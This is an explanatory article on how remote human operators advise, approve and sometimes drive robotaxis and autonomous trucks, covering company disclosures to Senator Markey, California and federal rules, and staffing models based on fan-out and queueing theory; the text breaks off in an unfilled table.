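# Remote human assistance and spoken instructions as oversight of autonomous vehicles, robots and software agents

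## How a driverless vehicle asks a person for help

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replace the driver, steers, brakes and monitors the road. Companies run these vehicles as taxis and shuttles in American cities and as freight trucks. They also employ people in offices, some on another continent, who help a vehicle over a data connection when it meets something the software cannot interpret. "Remote operator" is the general term for anyone outside the vehicle who advises or drives it over a network. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, about 70 such people were on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

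Remote operators' work is a form of oversight, which here means a person's ability to inform, correct or stop a system while it works. This definition excludes testing before release and investigation after a crash, though both matter for safety. A remote operator may have only some of the three abilities. For example, an operator who sees the street only when the vehicle sends a question can answer one about traffic cones, but can do nothing about a danger the software hasn't noticed.

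### What the vehicle has to manage alone

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineers' association SAE International and known in the industry as J3016. It defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, software does part of the work, but a person still drives and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. Level 4 is also limited to certain conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over, because the software stops the vehicle by itself if it cannot go on. Level 5 is the same without the limit to certain conditions. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the system is meant to do, and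 SAE International says the standard implies no judgment about performance, so a Level 4 vehicle can still drive badly.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers built it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. In one example from SAE International's standard, a truck may carry parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, but only on particular roads and in daylight. The software may still be unable to handle a situation within that domain. The standard's example of remote help is a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and can't find a way around them.

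A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder first, but the definition also covers stopping in its own lane, where it may block traffic. "Minimal" is therefore relative to what the vehicle can still do at that moment.

These definitions give the remote person a modest job. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that helps a vehicle continue its trip, and the ADS goes on driving while it receives it. The vehicle remains responsible for preventing collisions. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, including Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora (2026) replied in a letter that if nobody answers a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not suffer, because it can carry out a safe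 manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. With this design, an unanswered request delays the vehicle and may leave it blocking a lane.

### The range of human roles

A person outside a vehicle can help it in several ways, including by giving advice. These roles differ in who starts them and who steers and brakes.

| Role | What the person does | Who starts it | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
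| Advice on request | Answers a question, or suggests a lane or path | The vehicle | The ADS |
| Approval | Accepts or replaces a plan that the ADS proposes | The vehicle | The ADS |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches one or more vehicles for trouble | The company | The ADS, unless the person steps in |
| Stop command | Orders the vehicle to halt safely | The person | The ADS |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates over the network | The vehicle or the person | The remote person |
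| Physical retrieval | Goes to the vehicle and moves it | The company, once remote help has failed | The person on the spot |

Approval seems to take the least effort of these tasks, since the vehicle has already worked out what to do. Vehicles from Motional, a robotaxi developer, send the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator may approve the plan or suggest something else, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. An approval can carry more weight than advice when it gives the vehicle permission to depart from a default, rather than a missing fact. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says its operators approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

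According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), German law requires a Level 4 vehicle to go into a minimal risk condition whenever continuing would break a traffic regulation, and then to notify a "technical supervisor". This person may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has offered or suggest another. The vehicle must still verify the manoeuvre and can refuse it if someone might be at risk.

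Companies describe monitoring differently. Waymo says that its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle or group of vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its remote team does monitor the fleet, but that no team member takes part in a vehicle's decisions until the vehicle sends a request. Monitoring a fleet in this way differs from watching one car closely enough to catch a mistake. Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation because, they argue, a person can monitor effectively only with a defined idea of what to detect and how to react.

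The power to stop a vehicle is also hard to place among the roles, because it goes beyond answering questions. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, allows a remote assistant to prompt a minimal risk condition. Germany's technical supervisor may deactivate the vehicle. These powers are useful only if the person can learn that a stop is necessary.

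In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle in real time. Latency, the delay before information from one side reaches the other, matters much more here because the images the remote driver steers by are already old when they arrive. Tesla allows its operators to drive a vehicle directly only at low speed and as a last resort, so that the vehicle doesn't have to wait for someone to collect it. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a vehicle that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the vehicle to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo told the senator that nobody had used the tool outside training.

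### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response*, a description that the company published in May 2024, gives the example of a road crew that has set out cones in an unusual pattern. The ADS detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they are meant to close, so it sends a help request, a question from the machine to a person when it is unsure. The vehicle may still be moving when it asks. In its letter to the senator, Waymo adds that the ADS may ask even when it could confidently proceed, as a form of redundancy. This is looser than SAE International's definition, in which assistance is for situations that the ADS "cannot manage". Neither of Waymo's two public accounts specifies how much doubt triggers a request. Motional's vehicles, by contrast, make a safe manoeuvre such as a controlled stop before they ask, and most of the company's exchanges take place at a standstill or at very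 low speed.

Software then matches the request with an available assistant certified for that type of question. Some questions don't concern driving, such as whether the cabin is empty or clean. For the question about the cones, the assistant sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle perceives around it, and can rewind the recording to see how the scene came about. Having both views helps because a difference between them may be the reason the software needs help.

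The assistant may reply only that the left lane is closed, for example, and leave the ADS to work out what to do. The assistant may also ask for a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the vehicle to consider. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a truck has blocked a narrow street. Waymo's vehicles do not traditionally cross private driveways, but the assistant's guidance lets this one do so to make room for the truck to get through. As with May Mobility's approvals, the assistant is partly giving permission.

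While the request is open, the ADS keeps driving, or keeps the vehicle stationary, and continues to reassess the scene. The obstruction may move, or a better view of it may remove the doubt. Waymo puts the average time from request to reply at "a matter of seconds", of which transmission takes a fraction of a second each way, and says that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before any answer arrives. If so, the number of requests is a poor measure of how often a person changed what a vehicle did. The requests that do wait for an answer probably include most of the hard cases, because neither a few more seconds of sensor data nor a change in the scene could settle them.

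When a reply comes, the ADS compares it with current conditions and may accept, delay or reject it. Waymo's letter describes a video in which an assistant suggests a route, but the ADS waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. After the road clears, the vehicle reverses to create space, and the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, which it does. Once a vehicle proceeds on an assistant's advice, the assistant returns to a common pool and waits for the next request, probably from a different vehicle. If the ADS determines that stopping is safest, the vehicle may stop despite the advice. It can sometimes resume by itself later; otherwise, a roadside crew retrieves it.

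### What the vehicle's check can catch

The companies rely heavily on that comparison. All seven told the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. This claim is easy to believe in the cyclist's case, because the sensors could detect the cyclist clearly and the assistant's suggestion didn't change that.

Other questions leave the vehicle less able to check the person's answer. SAE International describes a vehicle that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed, replacing the software's judgment with their own. If the bag had been full of bricks, it is hard to see how the check would have caught the mistake, because the sensors had already registered an obstacle and the assistant had told the system to disregard it.

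Shi and colleagues warn that when an assistant declares an area drivable although the ADS had detected an object there, the vehicle may ignore the object and its collision avoidance may suffer. They treat this as leading the vehicle outside its operational design domain, and in such cases they would require the assistant to monitor the vehicle continuously. This is stricter than letting the assistant return to the pool as soon as the vehicle moves. The check is therefore a strong safeguard against bad paths through a scene that the ADS interprets correctly, but a much weaker one against a wrong answer about whatever it could not interpret. Senator Markey's office argues that a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle's encounter with a school bus in Austin casts doubt on the companies' claim.

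Some of the reassurance also depends on the word "control". Waymo says that its ADS is in control of the vehicle at all times. This seems right for the steering and brakes, but it leaves open who decided where the vehicle went. SAE International discourages the word because its technical, legal and popular meanings differ, and recommends saying who performs which part of the driving.

### An unsettled vocabulary

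The terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" first appeared in J3016 in the April 2021 revision. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the interviewer said both seemed a little ahead of the industry at the time, while one of the standard's drafters said adding them was among the more important changes. Five years later, the terms are in daily use but still have no fixed meanings. The publisher of the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), lists it as due for revision.

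Shi and colleagues reviewed the conflicting ways writers use terms for remote help. SAE International avoids "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently, but later researchers still use it, sometimes for remote driving alone and sometimes for every kind of remote help. A document discussed at the United Nations uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, while a research survey uses it only for tasks unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. Definitions of "remote" also differ. Under J3016, a remote driver may be sitting in the back seat, whereas several other documents require the person to be outside the vehicle.

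Their own proposal divides the vehicle's software into three stages. The "sense" stage builds a picture of the surroundings, the "plan" stage selects a manoeuvre and a path, and the "act" stage turns the path into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. If the vehicle uses the person's input in the first two stages, the person is giving remote assistance. If the input goes straight to the act stage, the person is driving. This distinction doesn't depend on what the person's desk looks like. An operator might turn a steering wheel to show how to treat a dark patch on the road, and this would still be assistance if the software used the movement as information about the patch and not as a command to the wheels.

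This distinction is clearer than the one in older definitions, but someone outside the company cannot tell assistance from driving by watching staff in the operations room. They would also need to know how the vehicle's software handles the staff's input. With Waymo's tool for creeping onto the shoulder, for example, a human prompt at a fixed steering angle might count as assistance or driving, depending on how the software handles it.

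Regulators still have to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. California's DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver to match J3016 after companies complained that the earlier wording departed from industry standards. The state adopted the new rules in April 2026.

### Instructions in ordinary language

In most of the exchanges described so far, the person responds in a preset format, by marking a lane, approving a plan or drawing a path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can take an ordinary sentence instead. It receives images, usually from several cameras, and text, often with measurements such as the current speed, and it outputs actions. For a robot arm, these may be small movements of the joints and gripper. For a vehicle, they may be a path for the next few seconds or direct values for steering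 and acceleration. One part of the model converts the images into lists of numbers and another does the same for fragments of the text, so that a single neural network can process them together. A typed instruction such as "stop behind the white van" enters as part of the text. A spoken one usually passes through speech recognition first, although some models accept audio directly. Sensing, planning and acting are less clearly separated in a VLA, because one network may do all three. The way instructions are checked also changes. Waymo's ADS compares a person's advice with what the sensors report, whereas a VLA processes the instruction and the camera images in the same computation. Any refusal of a bad instruction therefore has to come from the model's training or from a separate safety system built around it.

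## What companies disclose about staffing, delay and authority

Most of what the public knows about remote assistance, including much of the account above, comes from the companies that provide it. Only they hold the numbers needed to judge it, such as how often vehicles ask for help, how many people are on duty and how long an answer takes. Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce and transportation committee, sought these numbers in letters dated 3 February 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The letters put 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Nuro, which develops self-driving software for other manufacturers' vehicles. The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, and the inquiry into working practices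 became a political story. All seven companies had replied by 26 March, and the senator published his findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### The number nobody gave

The senator asked how many help sessions occur per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan. No company gave either figure. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate changes too fast for past results to mean much, and that companies count sessions so differently that a number could mislead. Waymo said it had materially reduced requests per mile over time, but gave no rate for the start or end of that period. Tesla reprinted the senator's questions in its letter but omitted this one, along with those about latency, past incidents and internal policies.

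Motional came closest to an answer. It said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped vehicles around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether it rose or fell. The total would have fallen by almost 90% if other kinds of request had stayed as common as before, but it could have risen if they had become much more common.

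The senator also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld their answers as confidential business information, and Aurora repeated that its specialists only advise. Zoox pointed to its crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and said those reports would mention any such role. Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault" incident, which does not establish whether remote assistance had contributed to any crash or near miss.

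The companies collect data on their remote assistance. Waymo breaks down requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and scores assistants on correctness and handling time. May Mobility keeps a database of remote interactions and searches it for sessions staff could have handled better. Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and resolve a request.

Outsiders can easily misread partial figures. In a footnote, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo operator who told Reuters in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements to California for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The senator's office considered the discrepancy unexplained, but the definition of "disengagement" may account for it. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department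 of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because of a failure or a danger. A vehicle that receives advice stays in autonomous mode, so both numbers could be right if the operator used "disengage" loosely to include giving advice.

### What they did give

The companies were more open about where their remote staff work and what qualifications the job requires. Several gave latency figures only after the senator's staff wrote to them again in March.

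| Company | One-way latency, in milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140; worst case 500 | Michigan | US | No |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with physical disabilities | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US | No |
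| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | No, but has a 2 mph tool for leaving a lane |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | US | No |

The latency column mixes medians, typical ranges and worst cases, so it can't be used to rank the companies. The senator asked about the whole interval from the vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, and then from the person's input until the vehicle acts on it. Most companies replied with just the time a signal takes to cross the network. Only Waymo described the longer interval, and its "matter of seconds" is an average. No company published its longest wait.

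In remote assistance, the time a person takes to respond matters more than the transmission delay. A vehicle travelling at 25 mph covers about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. A person could plausibly take five seconds to look at a street and choose an answer, and in that time a cyclist riding at 10 mph covers more than 20 metres. Advice is therefore likely to go out of date mainly while the person is thinking, regardless of where they are located.

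Waymo says that physical distance affects latency much less than the route through the network does, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Senator Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic latency. Both are right about the measurements, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way in an exchange that lasts seconds, which weakens the senator's latency argument against Waymo's Philippine centres. The office cites research that found problems at 300 milliseconds, but that research concerned remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

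The two sides disagree more deeply about whether help is ever urgent. The senator's office imagines a vehicle that is suddenly in danger and needs guidance within milliseconds. Waymo says that requests are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time, and Zoox says that its staff never have to respond fast enough to prevent one. Several companies add that a vehicle that loses its connection will find a place to stop. The senator's office reads this as an admission that the vehicles depend on the connection. That seems overstated, because a company might stop a vehicle it can no longer contact simply as a precaution, as Motional says it does. The office also notes that the companies' answer assumes a vehicle can always reach a safe stop unaided. This point deserves more weight, since a vehicle that needs help may already be somewhere bad to stop.

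### Exceptions to "advice only"

Tesla is the clearest exception, as the only one of the seven companies whose remote staff may steer and brake. An operator may take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and, if the automated driving system grants access, may then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that direct input must begin from a standstill and that the software first checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. At 10 mph, a delay of 300 milliseconds would put the vehicle more than a metre ahead of where the operator sees it, but Tesla gave no latency figure.

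Tesla's operators can also change the vehicle's trajectory, set a new destination, reboot its systems and "nudge" it a short way forwards or backwards. These actions are hard to classify as advice. Tesla lists the nudge as a command, separate from direct control, but does not explain who checks that the space is clear.

Waymo's tool for moving a vehicle slowly out of a fast lane is a narrower exception. Only its Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States, may use it. The team also deals with crashes, talks to police and arranges towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that no other Waymo assistants could move a stopped vehicle. Motional calls its help "guidance" but says an agent may "direct" a vehicle to move or stop at an emergency scene, while the ADS carries out the manoeuvre.

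Aurora, at the other extreme, says it built its trucks so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely. This protects the trucks from staff mistakes and from intruders, who would find no remote steering to take over if they broke into the network. But a truck that cannot move itself must wait for someone to reach it, which is the delay Tesla wants to avoid.

Remote driving appears to be more common outside the United States. Miller (2026) writes in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that the Chinese robotaxi companies Baidu and WeRide employ operators who can drive the vehicles, and considers Waymo's arrangement tame by comparison.

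Waymo has gone further than the other companies in letting an outsider check its description. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres examining whether the work there was remote assistance or remote driving. It concluded that Waymo's practices followed a 2023 guideline from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. That supports Waymo's claim about who drives, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the industry wrote the guideline and Senator Markey's office complains that the document doesn't identify the risks that remote assistance might introduce.

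### What Waymo's staffing ratio means

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to have published both the number of remote staff on duty and the size of its fleet. It has about 70 people on duty and 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about every 43 vehicles. The 70 includes only the people working at one time. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training.

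The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant overstates each assistant's load because it counts every vehicle Waymo owns, including those charging, being cleaned or waiting at a depot. Waymo says the fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. That is about 1,330 miles per vehicle, or an average of about 8 mph over all 168 hours of the week. If vehicles in service averaged 16 mph, including waits at traffic lights, about half the fleet would be out at a typical moment and the ratio would be nearer 21. The 16 mph is an assumption for illustration, and the true ratio will be higher at busy hours unless Waymo adds staff then.

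Seventy people on duty all week provide 705,600 minutes of work. Even if nobody paused between requests, that would allow an average of at most 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides, or less than 11 seconds per mile. Waymo reported "over" 400,000 rides and "over" 4 million miles, so the real limits are slightly lower. They are lower still for questions about driving, because some of the 70 are dealing with crashes or checking whether a cabin is empty.

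These limits rule out the suspicion that people in offices are secretly driving the cars. At most 70 vehicles could have a person's full attention at once, which is under 5% of the roughly 1,500 on the road in the illustration.

The published staffing figures give little indication of how often people help. Suppose an average answer takes ten seconds of an assistant's time. The figures would then allow more than ten answers per ride if staff were always busy, about one per ride if they were busy a tenth of the time, and about one every ten rides if they were busy a hundredth of the time. A company also needs spare staff for moments when many vehicles need help at once, so a low ratio of vehicles to assistants could reflect either frequent help or caution.

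Comparing ratios of staff to vehicles between companies would need the same care. Companies might count only the people on duty or everyone on the payroll, and they might include the whole fleet or only the vehicles carrying passengers. Changing either definition could alter the ratio several-fold even if the work stayed the same.

Working conditions also differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's work for less than eight hours and must take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically work for seven and a half hours. Waymo's shifts last nine hours, but assistants can log out whenever they are tired, and the software passes their tasks to someone else. None of the companies published error rates that would show whether these differences matter.

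Half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where contractors employ them under Waymo's supervision. They need a Philippine driving licence, good English and training in the road rules of the places where the vehicles drive. The senator's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, since road rules differ. Rules also differ between American states, and an assistant in Michigan who advises a car in San Francisco may not have passed a Californian test. It seems better to examine what an assistant knows about the particular street than which country issued the licence. Miller, who defends remote assistance in general, worries instead that overseas staff are difficult to hold to account.

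### The argument over secrecy

Waymo gives the most detailed argument for confidentiality. It says that disclosing how often its vehicles receive help would show domestic and foreign competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. It also says that its incident logs and operating limits would reveal what the vehicles cannot do, which it considers a risk to national security as well as to its business. Waymo also objects to disclosing this information in a letter to a senator, because the letter may become public without legal protection for trade secrets. Nuro adds that too much detail could create security weaknesses. Several companies offered private briefings, and some had already given them.

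This argument is persuasive for operating manuals and network details, but less so for one national average per thousand miles, from which a rival would learn little about how to build anything. Waymo already publishes the narratives of its crash reports without redaction, so it evidently accepts that some sensitive facts should be public.

Two of the companies' other objections are arguments for a better statistic. A regulator could resolve May Mobility's objection about incompatible definitions by writing one definition for all companies. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material because the software settles the vast majority before anyone replies. The share of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, which the senator also asked for, would address that objection.

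Senator Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Miller compares a request for help to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, and argues that vehicles that never asked would either freeze or continue with too little information. Miller also faults the industry for its reluctance to talk about the people involved. The frequency of help measures how much a service depends on people, which affects its cost and what happens when they are unavailable. Using it as a measure of safety could do harm if companies competed for the lowest figure by making their vehicles less likely to ask for help.

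Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, goes further than the senator and calls the assistants remote drivers. More usefully, he argues that safety should be assessed for the vehicle and the remote assistant together. Waymo's best-known safety figure already covers both, because its assistants were part of the service being measured. The company reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is evidence that the combination is safe, but it cannot show how much the assistants contributed or whether the result would hold if each of them served twice as many vehicles.

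### What the rules require

California regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to show them. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had struck her. The state's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. The DMV had also been learning about stranded robotaxis from social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

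The rules California adopted in April 2026 address part of this problem. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules set licensing and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies no longer file disengagement reports but must report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active traffic lane after which the vehicle cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long it took until a person drove the vehicle and what the company did to move it before then.

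The state will learn from this when remote advice failed. If an assistant's answer gets the vehicle moving again, the stop does not meet the definition, however long it lasted. Successful help is therefore not counted, and the senator's first question remains unanswered under these rules.

A separate California law, in force since July 2026, gives remote staff duties that apply even when the vehicle has not asked for help. Companies must keep a telephone line for emergency services and fit a two-way voice link to the vehicle. A remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, and either let an emergency official move it or move it as the official directs. A firefighter who sees a danger that the software has missed can therefore reach someone who can stop the vehicle or have it moved.

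A bill in the state senate would go much further. It would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing. These workers would have to be in the United States, hold a Californian licence and respond immediately to every call. A breach of the staffing ratio would cost $5,000. The bill's author says that remote operators are now responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time. That is consistent with the figure of 43, although Waymo's assistants answer a shared queue and are not assigned their own vehicles.

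If the requirement of one person for every three vehicles applied to Waymo's entire fleet, the company would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The committee's analysis gives no evidence for choosing three, but it does describe the failure that prompted the demand. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, city officials trying to reach Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold. A limit on waiting time would address that failure more directly than a fixed ratio, because the number of staff a fleet needs depends on how many requests arrive at once. In their published objections, the companies focus on another clause, which would require a technician at the scene within ten minutes. They call this impossible on highways where exits can be 60 miles apart.

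The bill would also require companies to send two state agencies monthly counts of incidents in which remote staff exercised "control" of a vehicle, and the agencies would post the counts online. Six of the seven companies say their remote staff never control the vehicles, so they could report zero and be truthful by their own account. A requirement to count the requests that remote staff answer would be harder to avoid.

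A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's taxi department set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require driving licences, Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. The bill would also cap each company at 200 vehicles. At Waymo's February ratio, about five people would assist a fleet of that size. Florida already requires remote operators to work in the United States, and the senator's February letter, relying on a 2020 paper, described it as the only state to do so. German law defines the role as that of a technical supervisor.

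No general federal standard covers remote operators in the United States. Zoox is a partial exception. Its vehicles need an exemption from NHTSA, which expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Both Republicans and Democrats have raised concerns about overseas staff. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the transportation secretary in February to investigate companies that use them (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Some companies have since advertised their use of domestic staff. *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reported one such announcement in August.

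Several federal proposals touch on the subject. A bill that Senator Markey introduced in January would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries. He has promised a second bill, which will set standards for remote operators' location and qualifications, for latency and for reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed national standards to keep autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency services, as described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). By then, the Trump administration was developing its own requirements for how the vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

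The SELF DRIVE Act, which the Republican congressman Bob Latta introduced in February, might affect remote operators more than any other proposal, although it is mainly about other things. It would create a national framework for autonomous vehicles. The version that California's senate analysts read in April would override all state and local rules on the subject, including California's training standards for remote staff and any staffing ratio that a state or city had adopted. No federal equivalent of those rules exists. The analysts thought it speculative whether Congress would pass the act, or would keep that clause if it did.

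## Models of how many machines one person can assist

Legislators who choose a staffing ratio, such as the one person for every three vehicles in California's bill, are in effect estimating how much attention each vehicle needs. Researchers in human-robot interaction began to measure this in the early 2000s, mostly by asking people to guide simulated robots. Their work gives an upper limit on how many machines one person can look after. Queueing theory, which call centres use to plan staffing, can be used to estimate how long a machine would wait for an answer when several people share the work.

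### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then spend with the robot, on average, to restore its performance. The largest number of robots is

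N = NT / IT + 1

If a robot works acceptably alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the person can help three other robots while it works alone, so N is 4. A driverless taxi that needed one minute of help after every 59 minutes alone would have a fan-out of 60.

Fan-out is much lower for remote driving. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a car has almost no neglect time while someone is steering it, so its fan-out is close to one. A company can still save some labour because vehicles spend part of the day parked. Madadi, Nadi and Verduijn (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks in the Netherlands in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. In their simulations, 0.6 operators per truck was always enough to avoid all delay, and 0.4 could be enough if small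 delays were acceptable. One person for every three vehicles is therefore close to what remote driving might require, but it looks very strict for vehicles that need only occasional advice.

The formula gives an upper limit, which holds only if the robots are identical, independent and need help at different moments, and if the person loses no time switching between them. The result also depends on the performance threshold. A company that tolerates longer stops can report a longer neglect time, and therefore a higher fan-out, for the same vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

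Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with a slightly different formula, which divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while it receives help. Participants used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze, and the researchers counted how many robots were moving on average. When obstacles filled 35% of the maze, the average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around obstacles they could sense. When obstacles filled 22%, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. Fan-out depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, so a ratio that suits wide suburban streets may not suit a city centre.

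The experiment also showed why neglect time is hard to measure in advance. People often stepped in before a robot got stuck, because they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to cope. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the person has to decide which one to help and then work out what it was doing. Waymo's software chooses which car each assistant helps, but the assistant still has to understand an unfamiliar street.

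Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting (WT):

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a study of people who each supervised four simulated military drones, including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice when a drone needed help. The predicted number fell by 36% even in a highly automated version in which operators dealt only with exceptions.

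For the taxi above, an average wait of one minute would cut the fan-out from 60 to about 30. A vehicle waiting in a queue takes none of the operator's attention, so the lower figure is best read as the number of vehicles one person can keep working acceptably. If a taxi's software recognises that it needs help and sends a request, the operator is relieved of most of the work of noticing which vehicles need attention.

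### How waits grow

Waymo's assistants answer requests from a shared pool, so a model should estimate how many assistants the whole fleet needs. Let λ be the number of requests per minute, c the number of assistants on duty and μ the number of requests each assistant can handle per minute, so that the average handling time is 1/μ minutes. The team's utilisation, the share of its time that requests take up, is λ / (cμ).

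If utilisation stays above 1, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them and the queue keeps growing. If it is below 1, the team eventually clears any backlog. Waits still become noticeable before utilisation reaches 1, because requests arrive unevenly and a team with little spare time takes a long while to clear the backlog from a busy minute.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a standard call-centre formula, Erlang C, to remote operators. It gives the probability P that a request arrives when everyone is busy. With A = λ/μ, the average number of operators that the requests would occupy, the formula is

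P = T / (S + T)

Here S is the sum of A^k / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1, and represents the situations in which at least one operator is free. T is (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A), and represents the situations in which all operators are busy. Requests that have to wait are held for an average of 1 / (cμ − λ) minutes. The formula applies when requests arrive independently and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones.

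In this illustrative example, 70 operators handle requests that take one minute each on average. The example does not describe any company's real demand.

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
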